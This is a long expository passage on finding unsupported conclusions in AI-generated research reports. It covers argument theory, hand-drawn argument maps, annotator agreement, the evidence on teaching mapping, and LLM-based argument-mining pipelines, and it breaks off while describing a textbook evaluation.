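# Detecting unsupported conclusions in long AI-generated reports by analysing their arguments

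## What makes a conclusion unsupported

Argument analysis sets out the reasons behind a text's conclusions and judges whether they are good enough. People have long applied it to speeches, court cases and newspaper columns, and more recently to long reports written by AI systems. These systems, often sold as "deep research" tools, search the web, compare what they find and write many pages that end in a finding or a recommendation. Such a report can have its facts right, cite real documents and read smoothly even though nothing in it supports its main conclusion. In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this gap.

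A conclusion is unsupported when the report's stated premises do not justify it at the strength and scope the report asserts. An unsupported conclusion may well be true.

Suppose a regional health authority commissions a report on scheduling software and receives forty pages. Page 12 gives evidence that average waiting times at three hospitals fell by 12% in the year after the software was installed. On page 15, the report restates this evidence as a finding that the software shortens waits. On page 38, it recommends the software for all thirty hospitals in the region.

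### The parts of an argument

A premise is a statement given as a reason for another statement, which is the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, an entry on the study of everyday reasoning, gives this example: forecasters expect a downpour later today, so you had better carry an umbrella. The forecast is the premise and the advice is the conclusion. Here the word "so" marks the conclusion, but such words are unreliable markers. "Because" can introduce a cause rather than a reason, and writers leave these words out when they think the context is clear enough.

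In longer texts, arguments have intermediate conclusions, which are drawn from earlier premises and then used as premises for later conclusions. For example, a finding on page 15 might support a recommendation on page 38.

A warrant is the general rule or assumption that justifies the step from evidence to conclusion. In the umbrella example, it is something like "on days of heavy rain, an umbrella is worth carrying", which people would rarely write down. A missing premise is any unstated assumption that a step depends on, whether a general rule or a particular fact. For example, the argument "The murderer was very strong, so George cannot be the murderer" needs the premise that George is not very strong.

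With that premise added, the two are linked premises, meaning they support the conclusion only when taken together. The murderer's strength has no bearing on George's guilt until we know something about George. Philosophers have had trouble defining this relation, and a paper in *ISSA Proceedings 2006* (2006) found little consensus even on what a good definition would have to achieve. A reviewer can usually rely on a rough test, which is to remove one premise and check whether the other still gives the conclusion any support. The distinction matters because one bad premise in a linked pair makes the whole step fail, whereas losing one of several independent reasons only weakens it.

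An undercutter is an objection that accepts the premises but denies that they support the conclusion. *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock, 2001) gives the standard example. An object looks red to you, so you conclude that it is red. Then you learn that red lights are shining on it. The object may still be red, since red things also look red under red light, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so. Pollock contrasts this with a rebutting objection, which is a reason to think the conclusion false. If all three hospitals also hired more nurses in the year they installed the software, that fact undercuts the finding on page 15 without showing that the software is useless.

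### Toulmin's layout

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin thought the traditional labels of major premise, minor premise and conclusion were too coarse, and in *The Uses of Argument* he looked to the law courts for better ones. When someone makes a claim, a doubter may ask, "What have you got to go on?" The answer is a set of facts, which Toulmin called data and many later writers call grounds. The doubter may then ask, "How do you get there?" More facts don't answer this question, because the doubter can ask it again about each new one. The answer has to be a warrant, which justifies the step from the data to the claim.

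A long report can cite many statistics and still leave its conclusion unsupported. If it draws a conclusion about thirty hospitals from data on three, adding five more footnoted statistics about the same three doesn't establish that they represent all thirty.

Toulmin's best-known example, as ICAR's *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)*, a page from a French research laboratory, presents it, has these parts:

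- Claim: Harry is a British subject.
- Grounds: he was born in Bermuda.
- Warrant: a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject.
- Backing, meaning the authority behind the warrant: the nationality statutes.
- Qualifier: "presumably".
- Rebuttal: unless both parents were aliens, or Harry has since taken American citizenship.

The qualifier states how strongly the grounds and warrant support the claim. The rebuttal lists the circumstances in which the warrant does not apply. Toulmin conceded that the distinction between grounds and warrants is not absolute, since one sentence can both state a fact and justify an inference. Two reviewers may therefore label a sentence differently and still agree about what is wrong with the argument.

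The Harry example also shows the difference between a true conclusion and a supported one. Suppose a writer knows only where Harry was born, and Harry has since become an American. The conclusion that he is presumably a British subject is false, but the premise supports it well. Now suppose Harry is a British subject, but the writer's only reason for thinking so is that he drinks a lot of tea. That conclusion is true but unsupported. Checking Harry's passport would establish whether each conclusion is true, but not how good the argument for it is.

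### Tests for a single step

The strictest test is validity. A step is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. Few steps in a research report could pass this test, and forecasts and most causal findings can't. Their premises support them in the way the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes, where the support is real but the conclusion could still be false, and further information may defeat the argument. A checker that required validity would therefore flag nearly every interesting sentence in a report, including the good ones.

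The philosophers Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair offered a looser standard in their 1977 textbook *Logical Self-Defense*. They asked whether an argument's premises are relevant (they give the conclusion some support), sufficient (they give it enough support) and acceptable to the argument's intended audience. The 12% fall at three hospitals is clearly relevant to the recommendation on page 38 but not sufficient to justify it. Whether the premise is acceptable depends on how much reason the reader has to trust the figure.

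The weak point in requiring "enough" support is that the word is hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* notes that Johnson and Blair illustrated relevance and sufficiency with examples but defined neither, and put no numbers on degrees of support. About thirty years later, Blair's *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* defended a continuing place for the criteria, though in "much-modified roles". Two psychologists, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, have proposed treating an argument's strength as a probability that depends on how far the reader already believed the conclusion, on the evidence, and on how strong the rival hypotheses are. This seems a fair description of what good reviewers do, and it means that two reviewers can rate the same step differently without either being mistaken.

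People have applied the sufficiency test at scale. *Assessing the Sufficiency of Arguments through Conclusion Generation* (2021) uses a collection in which the researchers Stab and Gurevych labelled all 1,029 arguments in 402 essays and judged 348 of them (33.8%) insufficient. The essays predate today's AI report writers, so insufficient arguments are not unique to machines.

### What the fault is not

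If waiting times at the three hospitals actually fell by 2%, the report's claim that they fell by 12% is false. The argument also fails in this case, because its premise is false, but the step from "12% at three hospitals" to "install it in all thirty" is no better or worse than before.

A correct figure can still have a citation that doesn't support it, such as a footnote to an unrelated paper on staff turnover. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from factual error, because a sentence can match its source even when the source is wrong or out of date. Both problems involve a mismatch between one sentence and something outside the report, whereas a conclusion is unsupported when the report's other sentences don't justify it, so a reviewer can check every footnote and still miss the problem.

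Poor prose is also a different problem from an unsupported conclusion, since both clumsy and polished wording can hide how strong an argument is. If a report draws a general conclusion from three hospitals, correcting a wrong figure, replacing a bad footnote and rewriting the paragraph would still leave it with evidence from only three hospitals.

### Forms the fault takes

The simplest kind of unsupported conclusion is one given with no support at all. A reviewer can identify it from the text alone, but it is not necessarily a fault, because no one can argue for everything. *Argumentation in Waltz's "Emerging Structure of International Politics"* (2024) counts 603 claims in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, an article by the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, and finds supporting evidence in the text for only 156 of them (26%). A claim without support becomes a problem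 when informed readers would dispute it and something important depends on it. Judging whether informed readers would dispute it takes some knowledge of the field.

Missing warrants are harder to judge because nearly all warrants go unstated, so an omission alone doesn't show that a conclusion is unsupported. *The Abuses of Argument* (Pineau, 2013), which tries to fit Johnson and Blair's faults onto Toulmin's layout, borrows the philosopher David Hitchcock's suggestion that when the author isn't there to explain how they got from grounds to claim, the reviewer should ask how someone *might* get there. Pineau's example is "John has been divorced three times, so we should not believe anything he says." One candidate warrant is that people who have divorced several times are not to be believed. Neither this warrant nor any other candidate has backing, so the premise is irrelevant. If a well-backed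 warrant were available, charity would require the reviewer to assume that the author meant it.

The usual advice is to supply the weakest assumption that would make the step work and then ask whether that assumption is plausible. The text can show that a step needs an assumption, but checking the assumption often requires facts from outside the report, such as whether the region's other hospitals resemble the three in the report.

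The philosopher Gerald Massey argued that we can prove an argument valid by showing that it has a valid form, but we can't prove it invalid by showing that it has an invalid form, because valid arguments have invalid forms too. The only systematic way to prove an argument invalid is to show that its premises are true and its conclusion is false. A reviewer who reports a missing warrant has therefore looked for a good warrant and not found one, which is weaker than a proof, and the finding should be worded to reflect that.

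Circular support occurs when a conclusion is among its own premises, either directly or after several steps. The nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately gave the example of arguing that unlimited freedom of speech must benefit the state because it serves the community's interest that everyone be perfectly free to express their sentiments. In a long report, the steps can be chapters apart, as when chapter 2 assumes a growth rate that chapter 6 derives from chapter 2. A patient reader can usually find such a loop from the report alone, but one kind of circularity depends on how a premise is known, which the wording of the argument doesn't show. Suppose a report argues that all members of the committee are old Etonians (former pupils of Eton College) and Fortesque is a member, so Fortesque is an old Etonian. This is circular if the only way to know the first premise was to check each member,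 including Fortesque, but not if a bylaw restricts membership to old Etonians.

A reviewer can also spot contradictory premises from the text, provided they remember page 4 when they reach page 31 and notice whether both passages concern the same quantity and period. Contradictory and circular arguments both pass the test of validity, because a statement follows from itself and, in classical logic, anything follows from premises that cannot all be true. So testing for validity would miss both faults, even though the test is too strict for most of a report.

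Overstatement means wording a conclusion more strongly or more broadly than the evidence allows. In Pineau's example, someone whose grandfather ate an egg every morning and lived a long and healthy life concludes that eating eggs regularly is not bad for anyone's health. The error can be described as a warrant too weak to support the conclusion as worded, or as a missing qualifier, since adding "it is possible that" to the conclusion would make the step acceptable with the same warrant. The second description suggests an easy fix, because an author can always soften a sentence but may be unable to get more data.

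Weakening a conclusion to fit its evidence can leave later conclusions that depend on it unsupported. If page 15 is revised to say "the software may shorten waits", that claim alone no longer justifies the recommendation on page 38 to buy the software for thirty hospitals. It is easy to see that one grandfather's experience doesn't support a claim about everyone, but in technical subjects a reviewer may need to know what a method can establish before judging whether a conclusion claims too much.

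Detecting omitted counter-evidence takes more outside knowledge than detecting the other forms of unsupported conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes suppressed evidence, like circular reasoning, as a fallacy of illegitimate presumption. The omission matters because a new premise can weaken a strong but defeasible argument, though it can never make a valid argument invalid. The hospital report might omit a fourth hospital where waits rose after installation, which would count directly against the finding, or it might omit the extra nurses, which would undercut the support for it. In both cases, pages 12 to 15 would look the same as if the omitted fact did not exist. A reviewer who has only the report can catch such an omission only when the evidence appears elsewhere in it and the conclusion ignores that evidence.

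### Measuring how well a checker does

Researchers mostly use the same few measures to test methods of finding these faults, whether by hand or with software, including recall and precision. Recall is the share of real faults that the checker finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real. If a report contains 20 unsupported conclusions and a checker flags 15 passages, 10 of them correctly, its recall is 50% and its precision is 67%.

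F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, usually given on a scale of 0 to 100. The checker just described scores 57. An F1 score needs a baseline for comparison. On the essay collection with 33.8% insufficient arguments, a program that called every argument insufficient would have perfect recall and an F1 of about 50.5.

Kappa measures how much two annotators agree on labels beyond chance: $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two annotators each labelled 33.8% of those essay arguments insufficient at random, they would agree on about 55% of the arguments. If two annotators who used the label at that same rate agreed on 80%, kappa would be about 0.55.

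## Mapping a report's argument by hand

An argument map is a diagram in which every statement has its own box and arrows run from premises to the conclusions the author uses them to support. The practice goes back at least to Richard Whately's *Elements of Logic* in the nineteenth century. Pencil and paper are still enough, though programs such as Rationale and MindMup make the boxes easier to move around. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder point out in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning* that such programs don't analyse the text or check the reasoning. The quality of a map therefore depends on the person drawing it.

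### The steps in order

The reviewer should read the whole report before starting to map its argument. In *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, Stab and Gurevych (2016) required annotators to read each student essay in full before labelling it, because they had found in an earlier study that annotators agreed more when they knew an essay's topic and its author's position.

Next, the reviewer should find the main conclusion and write it at the top of the page. Davies and colleagues suggest asking "What's the point?" In a report, the answer is usually a recommendation, and its wording may vary between sections, for example from "should require" in the summary to "should consider" in the last chapter. The reviewer should copy each version exactly, because the evidence may be enough to support one but not the other.

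The reviewer then works backwards from the report's main conclusion, finding the reasons given for it and then the reasons for those. Davies and colleagues instead start by numbering every claim in the passage. That suits a letter to the editor, but Kenneth Waltz's article had 603 claims, and a forty-page report could easily have more. Working backwards leaves out claims that don't support the main conclusion. The reviewer can end a branch at a statement that readers will accept without more argument, and what they will accept depends on the subject. Davies and colleagues would take a housemate's word that there is no milk in the fridge, but not that reptilian aliens are plotting to take over the planet.

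Each box should hold one complete sentence that could be true or false, with no "because" or "therefore" inside it, so compound sentences need splitting. Davies and colleagues give the example of a claim that poor people outweigh rich people in a democracy because they are more numerous, which becomes two boxes and an arrow. Sentences joined by "and" cause more trouble in reports. If the hospital report had a sentence claiming that the software shortened waits and pleased patients, with a footnote about waits, a single box would make the footnote look like evidence for both claims. Giving one statement several boxes is the opposite fault, and is also common in long texts. A finding that appears on pages 15, 22 and 30 is one reason and belongs in one box.

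Then the reviewer decides which premises are linked by removing one and checking whether the other still gives any support. The result can depend on which premise is removed. In an example from Davies and colleagues, someone argues for a holiday in Rome because it would let the family visit relatives, and because the family really needs to visit them. The chance to visit is some reason to go even without the need, but the need is no reason to go to Rome unless the relatives are there. Davies and colleagues draw such a pair as linked. Stab and Gurevych left the distinction between linked and separate premises out of their annotation scheme, noting that it is often ambiguous in real texts.

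Davies and colleagues teach two rules for finding missing premises. The Rabbit Rule, named after the rabbit pulled from a hat, is that every term in the conclusion must also appear in a premise. The Holding Hands Rule is that any term that appears in a premise but not in the conclusion must also appear in another premise. Suppose a report argues that only art that represents the world can appeal to a broad audience for generations, so the painting *Blue Poles* will not appeal to a broad audience. The Rabbit Rule requires a premise that mentions *Blue Poles*, and the Holding Hands Rule requires it to mention representing the world. So the missing premise is that *Blue Poles* does not represent the world, which a critic can now dispute. When the author meant a step to be only probable, these mechanical rules tend to produce a premise stronger than the author needed, and the reviewer should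 then weaken it. Premises the reviewer adds need a visible mark, such as a dashed border, so that nobody mistakes them for the report's own words.

The reviewer marks the faults last. An objection to a premise attaches to that premise's box, while an undercutter, which is an objection to an inference, attaches to the arrow. Davies and colleagues leave objections to inferences out of their chapter, so a reviewer who follows it has to add this step. The reviewer can find undercutters by asking, for each arrow, how the premise could be true and the conclusion false. The reviewer also marks each conclusion with nothing beneath it and decides whether an informed reader would dispute it.

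### A constructed example

Here is a made-up memo about AI companies ("labs") and third-party testing, in which an outside organisation examines a company's systems for dangerous behaviour.

1. Labs with third-party testing reported fewer incidents.
2. So testing reduces incidents.
3. Testing is cheap.
4. Therefore governments should require it of every developer.

Claim 4 is the main conclusion. Claim 2 is an intermediate conclusion between claims 1 and 4. Claims 2 and 3 are linked in the same lopsided way as the Rome premises, since cheapness is no reason to require something that doesn't work. With the missing premises written in and lettered, the map looks like this, each statement resting on those indented beneath it:

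- 4. Governments should require third-party testing of every developer.
  - 2. Testing reduces incidents.
    - 1. Labs with third-party testing reported fewer incidents.
    - A (unstated). Labs that reported fewer incidents had fewer incidents.
    - B (unstated). No other difference between the labs explains the lower number.
  - 3. Testing is cheap. (Nothing beneath it.)
  - C (unstated). Testing would do for every developer what it did for these labs.
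  - D (unstated). The benefits of a requirement outweigh all its costs.

The step from claim 1 to claim 2 goes from a correlation to a cause. The Holding Hands Rule also reveals a smaller problem, because "reported" appears in claim 1 but not in claim 2. Labs may differ in what they count as an incident. Even if the counts are comparable, the labs that hire outside testers may be more careful, and may have had fewer incidents even before testing began. Learning that they did would undercut the step, though testing might still work. Comparing the same labs' incident counts from before and after testing began would help fill this gap, though something else might have changed at the same time.

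Even if testing did reduce incidents at these labs, the memo gives no reason to extend that result to "every developer". A two-person company adapting somebody else's model may have few incidents to prevent. And if the labs in the comparison chose to bring in testers, a legal requirement would also cover companies that had chosen not to, and some of those would look for the most lenient tester they could find.

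The remaining gap is that the memo doesn't compare the drawbacks of requiring tests with the benefits. Claim 3 has no evidence beneath it, and even if it is true, the price of a test is only one drawback. Others might include delay, the exposure of confidential systems, and false reassurance when a poor test finds nothing. The memo also doesn't give the size of the benefit, since "fewer incidents" could mean one fewer or a hundred fewer. The blogger Scott Alexander describes the same gap in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, an essay attacking argument maps. He argues that nobody can conclude from "lockdowns hurt the economy" that lockdowns are bad without estimating the size of that harm, the other harms and the benefits, and comparing them for a specific proposal. Premise D marks where the memo needed such a comparison, but adding the premise to the map doesn't supply one.

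### Charitable and literal readings

A reviewer can read a report literally, considering only what the author wrote, or charitably, taking loose wording in its most defensible sense and supplying the assumptions a sensible author would probably have made. The two readings can lead to different judgements of the same sentence. Taken literally, claim 2 is an unqualified causal statement about testing in general, which a comparison between some labs doesn't support. A charitable reviewer would take it to mean that testing probably helped at these labs. The step from claim 1 is then weak but perhaps acceptable, if the reviewer has other grounds for thinking the labs were otherwise alike.

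However, the charitable reading weakens the support for claim 4, because "testing probably helped at these labs" is a weaker basis for a universal requirement than "testing reduces incidents". To make claim 4 defensible as well, the reviewer would have to read "every developer" as "large developers" and "require" as "try out", and would then be assessing a different memo. A sensible limit is that a reviewer may fill in what the author left unsaid but not change what the author said.

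Sometimes the fault found in an argument depends on how the argument is read. Davies and colleagues discuss a burger chain's slogan that bigger burgers are better and that Hungry Jack's burgers are bigger. Taken literally, the slogan contains two assertions and no conclusion. They read it as an argument for the unstated conclusion that Hungry Jack's burgers are better, and call that argument a non sequitur. But the conclusion does follow if "the bigger the better" is a strict rule, in which case the fault is that the rule is false. The inference is weak if the rule is only a rough tendency.

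When the literal and charitable readings disagree, it is most useful to report both verdicts. Claim 4 is unsupported as worded, but a trial at large labs would have some support. Someone about to draft a law from claim 4 needs the literal verdict, while the charitable one can help a reader decide whether the idea deserves more research.

### How far people agree on a map

Another reviewer might have mapped the memo differently and found different gaps. Stab and Gurevych tested agreement by having three annotators, guided by 31 pages of instructions, independently mark up 80 student essays. The annotators labelled each essay's major claim (its main conclusion), the claims for or against it, and the premises, then linked each premise to whatever it supported or attacked. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88 for major claims and 0.83 for premises, but only 0.64 for the other claims. These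 are intermediate conclusions, like claim 2 in the memo, and finding them is much of a reviewer's work.

Kappa for support links was 0.71, just above the level at which Stab and Gurevych allow tentative conclusions. Raw agreement was higher, at 92%, mainly because most pairs of statements have no link and annotators easily agree about those. Even 0.71 probably overstates how well annotators would agree on long reports. The annotators could link only statements in the same paragraph, whereas the hospital report's recommendation on page 38 rests on a finding on page 15. Each premise could also have only one target, which removed some of the harder decisions.

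In other essay collections, annotators also agreed less on the relations between the components of an argument than on the components themselves. *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Over 120 essays, three annotators reached 0.81 on components and 0.58 on relations, partly because disagreements about components carry over into the relations. Two annotators who scored the same essays for overall quality reached 0.95, so people can agree closely on how good an essay is while disagreeing about how its argument fits together. *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025), which covers 226 Chinese essays, reported a kappa of 0.95 for where each unit of argument begins and ends and 0.68 for relations.

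Messier writing can also lower agreement on the parts of an argument. For the student peer reviews in *A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German* (2020), alpha for claims and premises was only about 0.51 to 0.55. These annotators only had to identify what the writer had offered each premise to support, without judging whether it was any good. Agreement on the logic of a whole report is harder to get. For an important recommendation, it therefore seems worth having two people map the main branch separately and compare their maps. Where the maps differ, the report may well be ambiguous.

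### What mapping courses achieve

Much of the research on mapping concerns students. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) reports on a 12-week Princeton seminar that 105 first-year students took between 2013 and 2017, in seven groups of fifteen. The students mapped excerpts from philosophy papers and received detailed feedback every week. They and 56 first-years outside the seminar took Logical Reasoning sections of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, at the start and end of term. On average, seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end than at the start, compared with 0.5 more for the others. The difference in gains was 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04).

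The university's enrolment rules prevented random assignment. The seminar group started lower, at 15.9 correct answers against 17.4, and students with lower starting scores tended to gain more in either group. After Cullen and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, the seminar's advantage fell from about 2.1 questions to 1.5, still clearly above zero. Boggess and Bendit-Shtull reanalysed the data in *Analysis of Argument Visualization Study*, using methods that match or reweight students to make the groups comparable, and also found that the training raised scores. These methods can balance the groups only on recorded characteristics.

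Cullen and colleagues also had a grader score essays without knowing who wrote them or what the study was testing. Fifteen seminar students did better than 44 students from a lecture course with the same readings and topics, with an effect size of 0.87 (0.26 to 1.48). The essays are closer to a reviewer's work than a multiple-choice test is, because two of the three grading criteria were how accurately the essay presented the arguments and how well the student understood them. The study can't show how much of either gain came from the maps, because seminar students also had small groups, close reading and individual feedback, while the comparison students had no intensive training in argument analysis.

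Larger claims for mapping rest on weaker study designs. van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course. The average gain was about 0.7 standard deviations, and 0.85 in the 15 courses that used mapping most intensively. He compared these gains with 0.11 for an ordinary semester at university and 0.34 for critical-thinking courses in general. Van Gelder, who developed the Rationale software, acknowledged the main weakness of the evidence, which is that nobody had ever run a large randomised trial comparing mapping with another way of teaching the same subject.

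The lack of control groups probably explains only a little of the gap between mapping and other courses. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) summarises a meta-analysis of all kinds of critical-thinking teaching, in which uncontrolled before-and-after studies averaged 0.39 and true experiments 0.30. The choice of test may matter more. Most earlier mapping studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which Cullen and colleagues criticise for low internal consistency and for having two forms that share some items. In studies where students took both that test and the LSAT, their LSAT gains were a third as large. At that ratio, a gain of 0.7 on the California test would correspond to less than 0.25 on the LSAT, which would make the Princeton result unusually good.

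Studies in other settings offer some support. *Improving First-Year Writing Using Argument Diagramming*, by Harrell and Wetzel (2015), found that diagramming improved students' argumentative writing even after controlling for several other plausible influences. But *Charting the field* (2025) reviewed 45 studies in higher education, of which 34 were quasi-experiments and 26 had fewer than 50 participants, and concluded that robust evidence is still limited. Mapping courses probably improve reasoning, but the size of the improvement is not yet known.

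### Long professional documents, and the time mapping takes

A reviewer with a forty-page report needs to know whether people who map it find more of its unsupported conclusions than people who only read it carefully. No published study seems to have tested this. The outcomes in *Charting the field* are achievement tests, essays, students' own maps, and mixtures of these with surveys, interviews and presentations. Charles Rathkopf, of the Jülich Research Center in Germany, complains that researchers have concentrated on whether mapping builds lasting skill and have paid less attention to how a map helps someone evaluate an argument in front of them.

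The nearest evidence comes from engineering safety cases, which set out the evidence and argument that a system, such as a railway signal or an aircraft component, is safe to operate. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight looked for fallacious reasoning in three industrial safety cases and called its frequency "significant". So expert readers can find faulty reasoning in long documents that professionals wrote with care. But these were real documents, with no list of true faults to check the findings against, so the study can't show how many faults the readers missed or whether a different method would have found more.

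*Critical Thinking in the Intelligence Community* (Lengbeyer, 2014) maps an argument about Iraq's nuclear activities around 2002 as an extended illustration from intelligence analysis. Lengbeyer accepts that the value of mapping will depend on how it compares with rival methods.

Mapping is also slow and hard to do well. Van Gelder reports that even philosophers and others with training can find it surprisingly hard to extract the argument from a short text, and that instructors who map well are scarce. Cullen and colleagues designed their course around at least ten hours of practice a week, or about 120 hours over the term, and their students still made mistakes such as drawing linked premises as independent reasons and leaving out important assumptions. A three-hour class covered three or four excerpts, including discussion, or 45 minutes to an hour each. At that pace, mapping twenty passages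 of similar difficulty from a long report would take 15 to 20 hours. An experienced reviewer would presumably be faster, but Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues write in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that they want software to help because manual review of safety arguments is often labour-intensive and depends on expensive expertise. Most reviewers will have time to map only the branches beneath the one or two recommendations that somebody is likely to act on.

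### The Leverage report and the case against mapping

When people propose argument mapping for hard questions such as AI policy, others sometimes point them to a negative report by Leverage Research, an American research organisation. Leverage did the work in the early 2010s and published it in 2020, with an addendum saying that later developments had confirmed its assessment. A forum post, *Response to Leverage's research report on "argument mapping"*, disputes the findings. According to the post, Leverage was looking for gains of 10 to 100 times for groups trying to reach consensus, but its author thinks even a 10% gain would be enormously valuable on important questions in AI safety or policy. The post also objects that Leverage relied too much on formal logic, chose poor test topics such as "Whether the world needs saving", and left out Kialo, a popular website where users build trees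 of arguments for and against a claim.

The author admits to having half-skimmed the report, so some of these complaints may be unfair. The strongest doesn't depend on fine details. It is that Leverage asked whether mapping brings the participants in a dispute to agree, and paid little attention to third parties, such as a policymaker who wants to know whether one side ever answered the other's objection. Consensus was its own research area at Leverage, and Anders (2021), a Leverage report on discussion norms, describes a different route to it, in which people examine one another's ways of thinking as they argue. Someone checking a finished report for unsupported conclusions is in the policymaker's position, so a method could be useful to them even if it fails completely at reconciling opponents.

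The teaching evidence favours Leverage's conclusion that good maps need highly skilled contributors. The post rejects this conclusion as misleading and blames Leverage's use of formal, deductive methods, but van Gelder's trained philosophers and Cullen's students found mapping hard even though they weren't doing formal logic.

Alexander's objection applies to readers as well as to opponents in a debate. He thinks real arguments almost never depend on a false fact or a named fallacy, and that splitting them into premises and conclusions misleads more than it helps. Joyce, in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, replies that her organisation's maps are meant to lay out everything people have argued about an issue, not to win arguments or bring two strangers to agree. That answers much of Alexander's essay, but not his point about how much weight an argument deserves. He recalls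 a panel on why people disagree about AI risk. Its best answer was that some people trust a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, while others distrust such arguments and expect things to change slowly, as they usually have. Both sides could accept the same map and still disagree. Some programs let the user thicken an arrow to show stronger support, but the user still has to judge how strong the support is.

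## Extracting the argument map automatically

Mapping arguments by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Argument mining software takes ordinary text and returns a list of statements and the arrows between them, usually within minutes. The share of correct arrows depends heavily on the kind of text, and also on what the researchers count as correct.

### Four tasks and how researchers score them

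Suppose the hospital report contains this passage: "Average waits at three hospitals fell by 12% in the year after installation. Therefore the software shortens waits." Das, Vaibhav and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Argument Mining through Autoregressive Argumentative Structure Prediction*, divide the work of mapping such a text into four tasks:

1. Find the spans, meaning the stretches of text that belong to the argument.
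2. Label each span, for example as a premise, a claim or a major claim (the main conclusion).
3. Link the spans, by deciding which ones bear on which.
4. Type each link as support or attack.

The number of decisions in the third task grows quickly with the length of the text. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) defines the task as deciding, for any pair of statements, whether a link runs from one to the other. Ten statements make 90 ordered pairs, and the 603 claims in Waltz's article make about 363,000.

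The usual score for each task is F1, measured against maps that human annotators drew. Das and colleagues count a span as correct only if it starts and ends at exactly the same words as the annotators' span, and a link only if both of its spans are correct. If the software includes the word "Therefore" in the second span and the annotators left it out, that counts as one false span and one missed span. The link from the 12% figure then also counts as both false and missed, although a reader would consider the two maps the same. If software got 80% of spans exactly right and its errors were independent, it would have both spans right for only 64% of links, even before counting mistakes about which spans are linked.

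*Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations* (Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues, 2026) also reports more lenient scores, which accept a span if at least half of it overlaps with the annotators' version. Some studies skip the first task and supply the correct spans, so a reported accuracy of 90% may refer only to labelling sentences that were already picked out. Researchers also average their scores in different ways. Micro-F1 pools all the cases, so common labels dominate it, while macro-F1 gives a rare label such as "attack" the same weight as a common one.

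Early systems fed hand-designed features, such as a sentence's position and syntax, to standard statistical classifiers. Neural networks then learned such cues from annotated text. Researchers fine-tuned general language models such as BERT by training them further on labelled examples. Many of the latest systems skip that training and prompt a large language model with written instructions. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) traces the gains on a collection of over 25,000 sentences about topics such as nuclear energy and school uniforms. The software classifies each sentence as arguing for a position, against it or neither. Older neural networks reached at most 45%, BERT about 58%, a hybrid of BERT and GPT-4 68.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with prompting alone, 78.0%. But the sentences were already separated, and the task did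 not include linking them to one another.

### A pipeline, step by step

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) aims to produce much the same map that a human reviewer would draw, including missing premises, linked premises and undercutters. The system sends a language model a series of separate prompts and involves no model training. They split the task up because they think current models often lose track of the overall structure when they map an argument in one pass. One of their examples is an argument that a teacher will have to pass every student, because students who fail would drop out and the college's board doesn't want to lose their fees. That could change if the college put academic merit first, but in the example the director has said that financial balance is the priority.

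The model first lists only the statements that contribute to the argument. It then merges statements that repeat or elaborate on each other, and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own, for instance by replacing pronouns with names. Merging would help when a long report repeats a finding on several pages. But Pirozelli and colleagues also have the model merge a conditional statement with its consequence, which removes the arrow between them, so a reviewer can no longer question that step.

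Next, the model picks the main conclusion. The system then gives it the full text, the list of statements and the main conclusion, and prompts it to identify which statements support or attack that conclusion. Each statement it identifies joins a queue, and the system repeats the prompt for each queued statement until the queue is empty. The search thus works backwards from the main conclusion, as a human reviewer might. Because it can miss statements, the system finally prompts the model to work out where each remaining statement belongs.

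In the remaining steps, the model sorts premises into linked and independent ones, proposes missing premises for each link, and checks whether each attack is really an undercutter. Finally, if A supports B and B supports C, the system removes any direct arrow from A to C. For the teacher argument, the finished map has six statements from the text and two that the model supplied. The first supplied premise is that a board worried about fees will take measures to stop students from failing. The second is that the teacher has to follow the board's wishes, which is useful to include because a critic might well dispute it.

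The system doesn't allow loops. During the search it considers only statements it hasn't yet visited, and if attaching a leftover statement would create a cycle, it merges the statements involved into one box. Pirozelli and colleagues reason that a premise can't get independent justification from its own conclusion. That is correct, but some reports do argue in circles, and a reviewer wants to know when they do. If chapters 2 and 6 relied on each other for a growth rate, the system would either leave out the arrow that closes the circle or merge the two claims into one box, and the reviewer would see no sign of the fault in the map.

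### The textbook test

Pirozelli and colleagues ran the pipeline with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, three OpenAI models from 2025. They first tested it on 42 arguments from a textbook on argument analysis, whose author had diagrammed each one. The arguments averaged 332 characters, or roughly fifty to sixty words.

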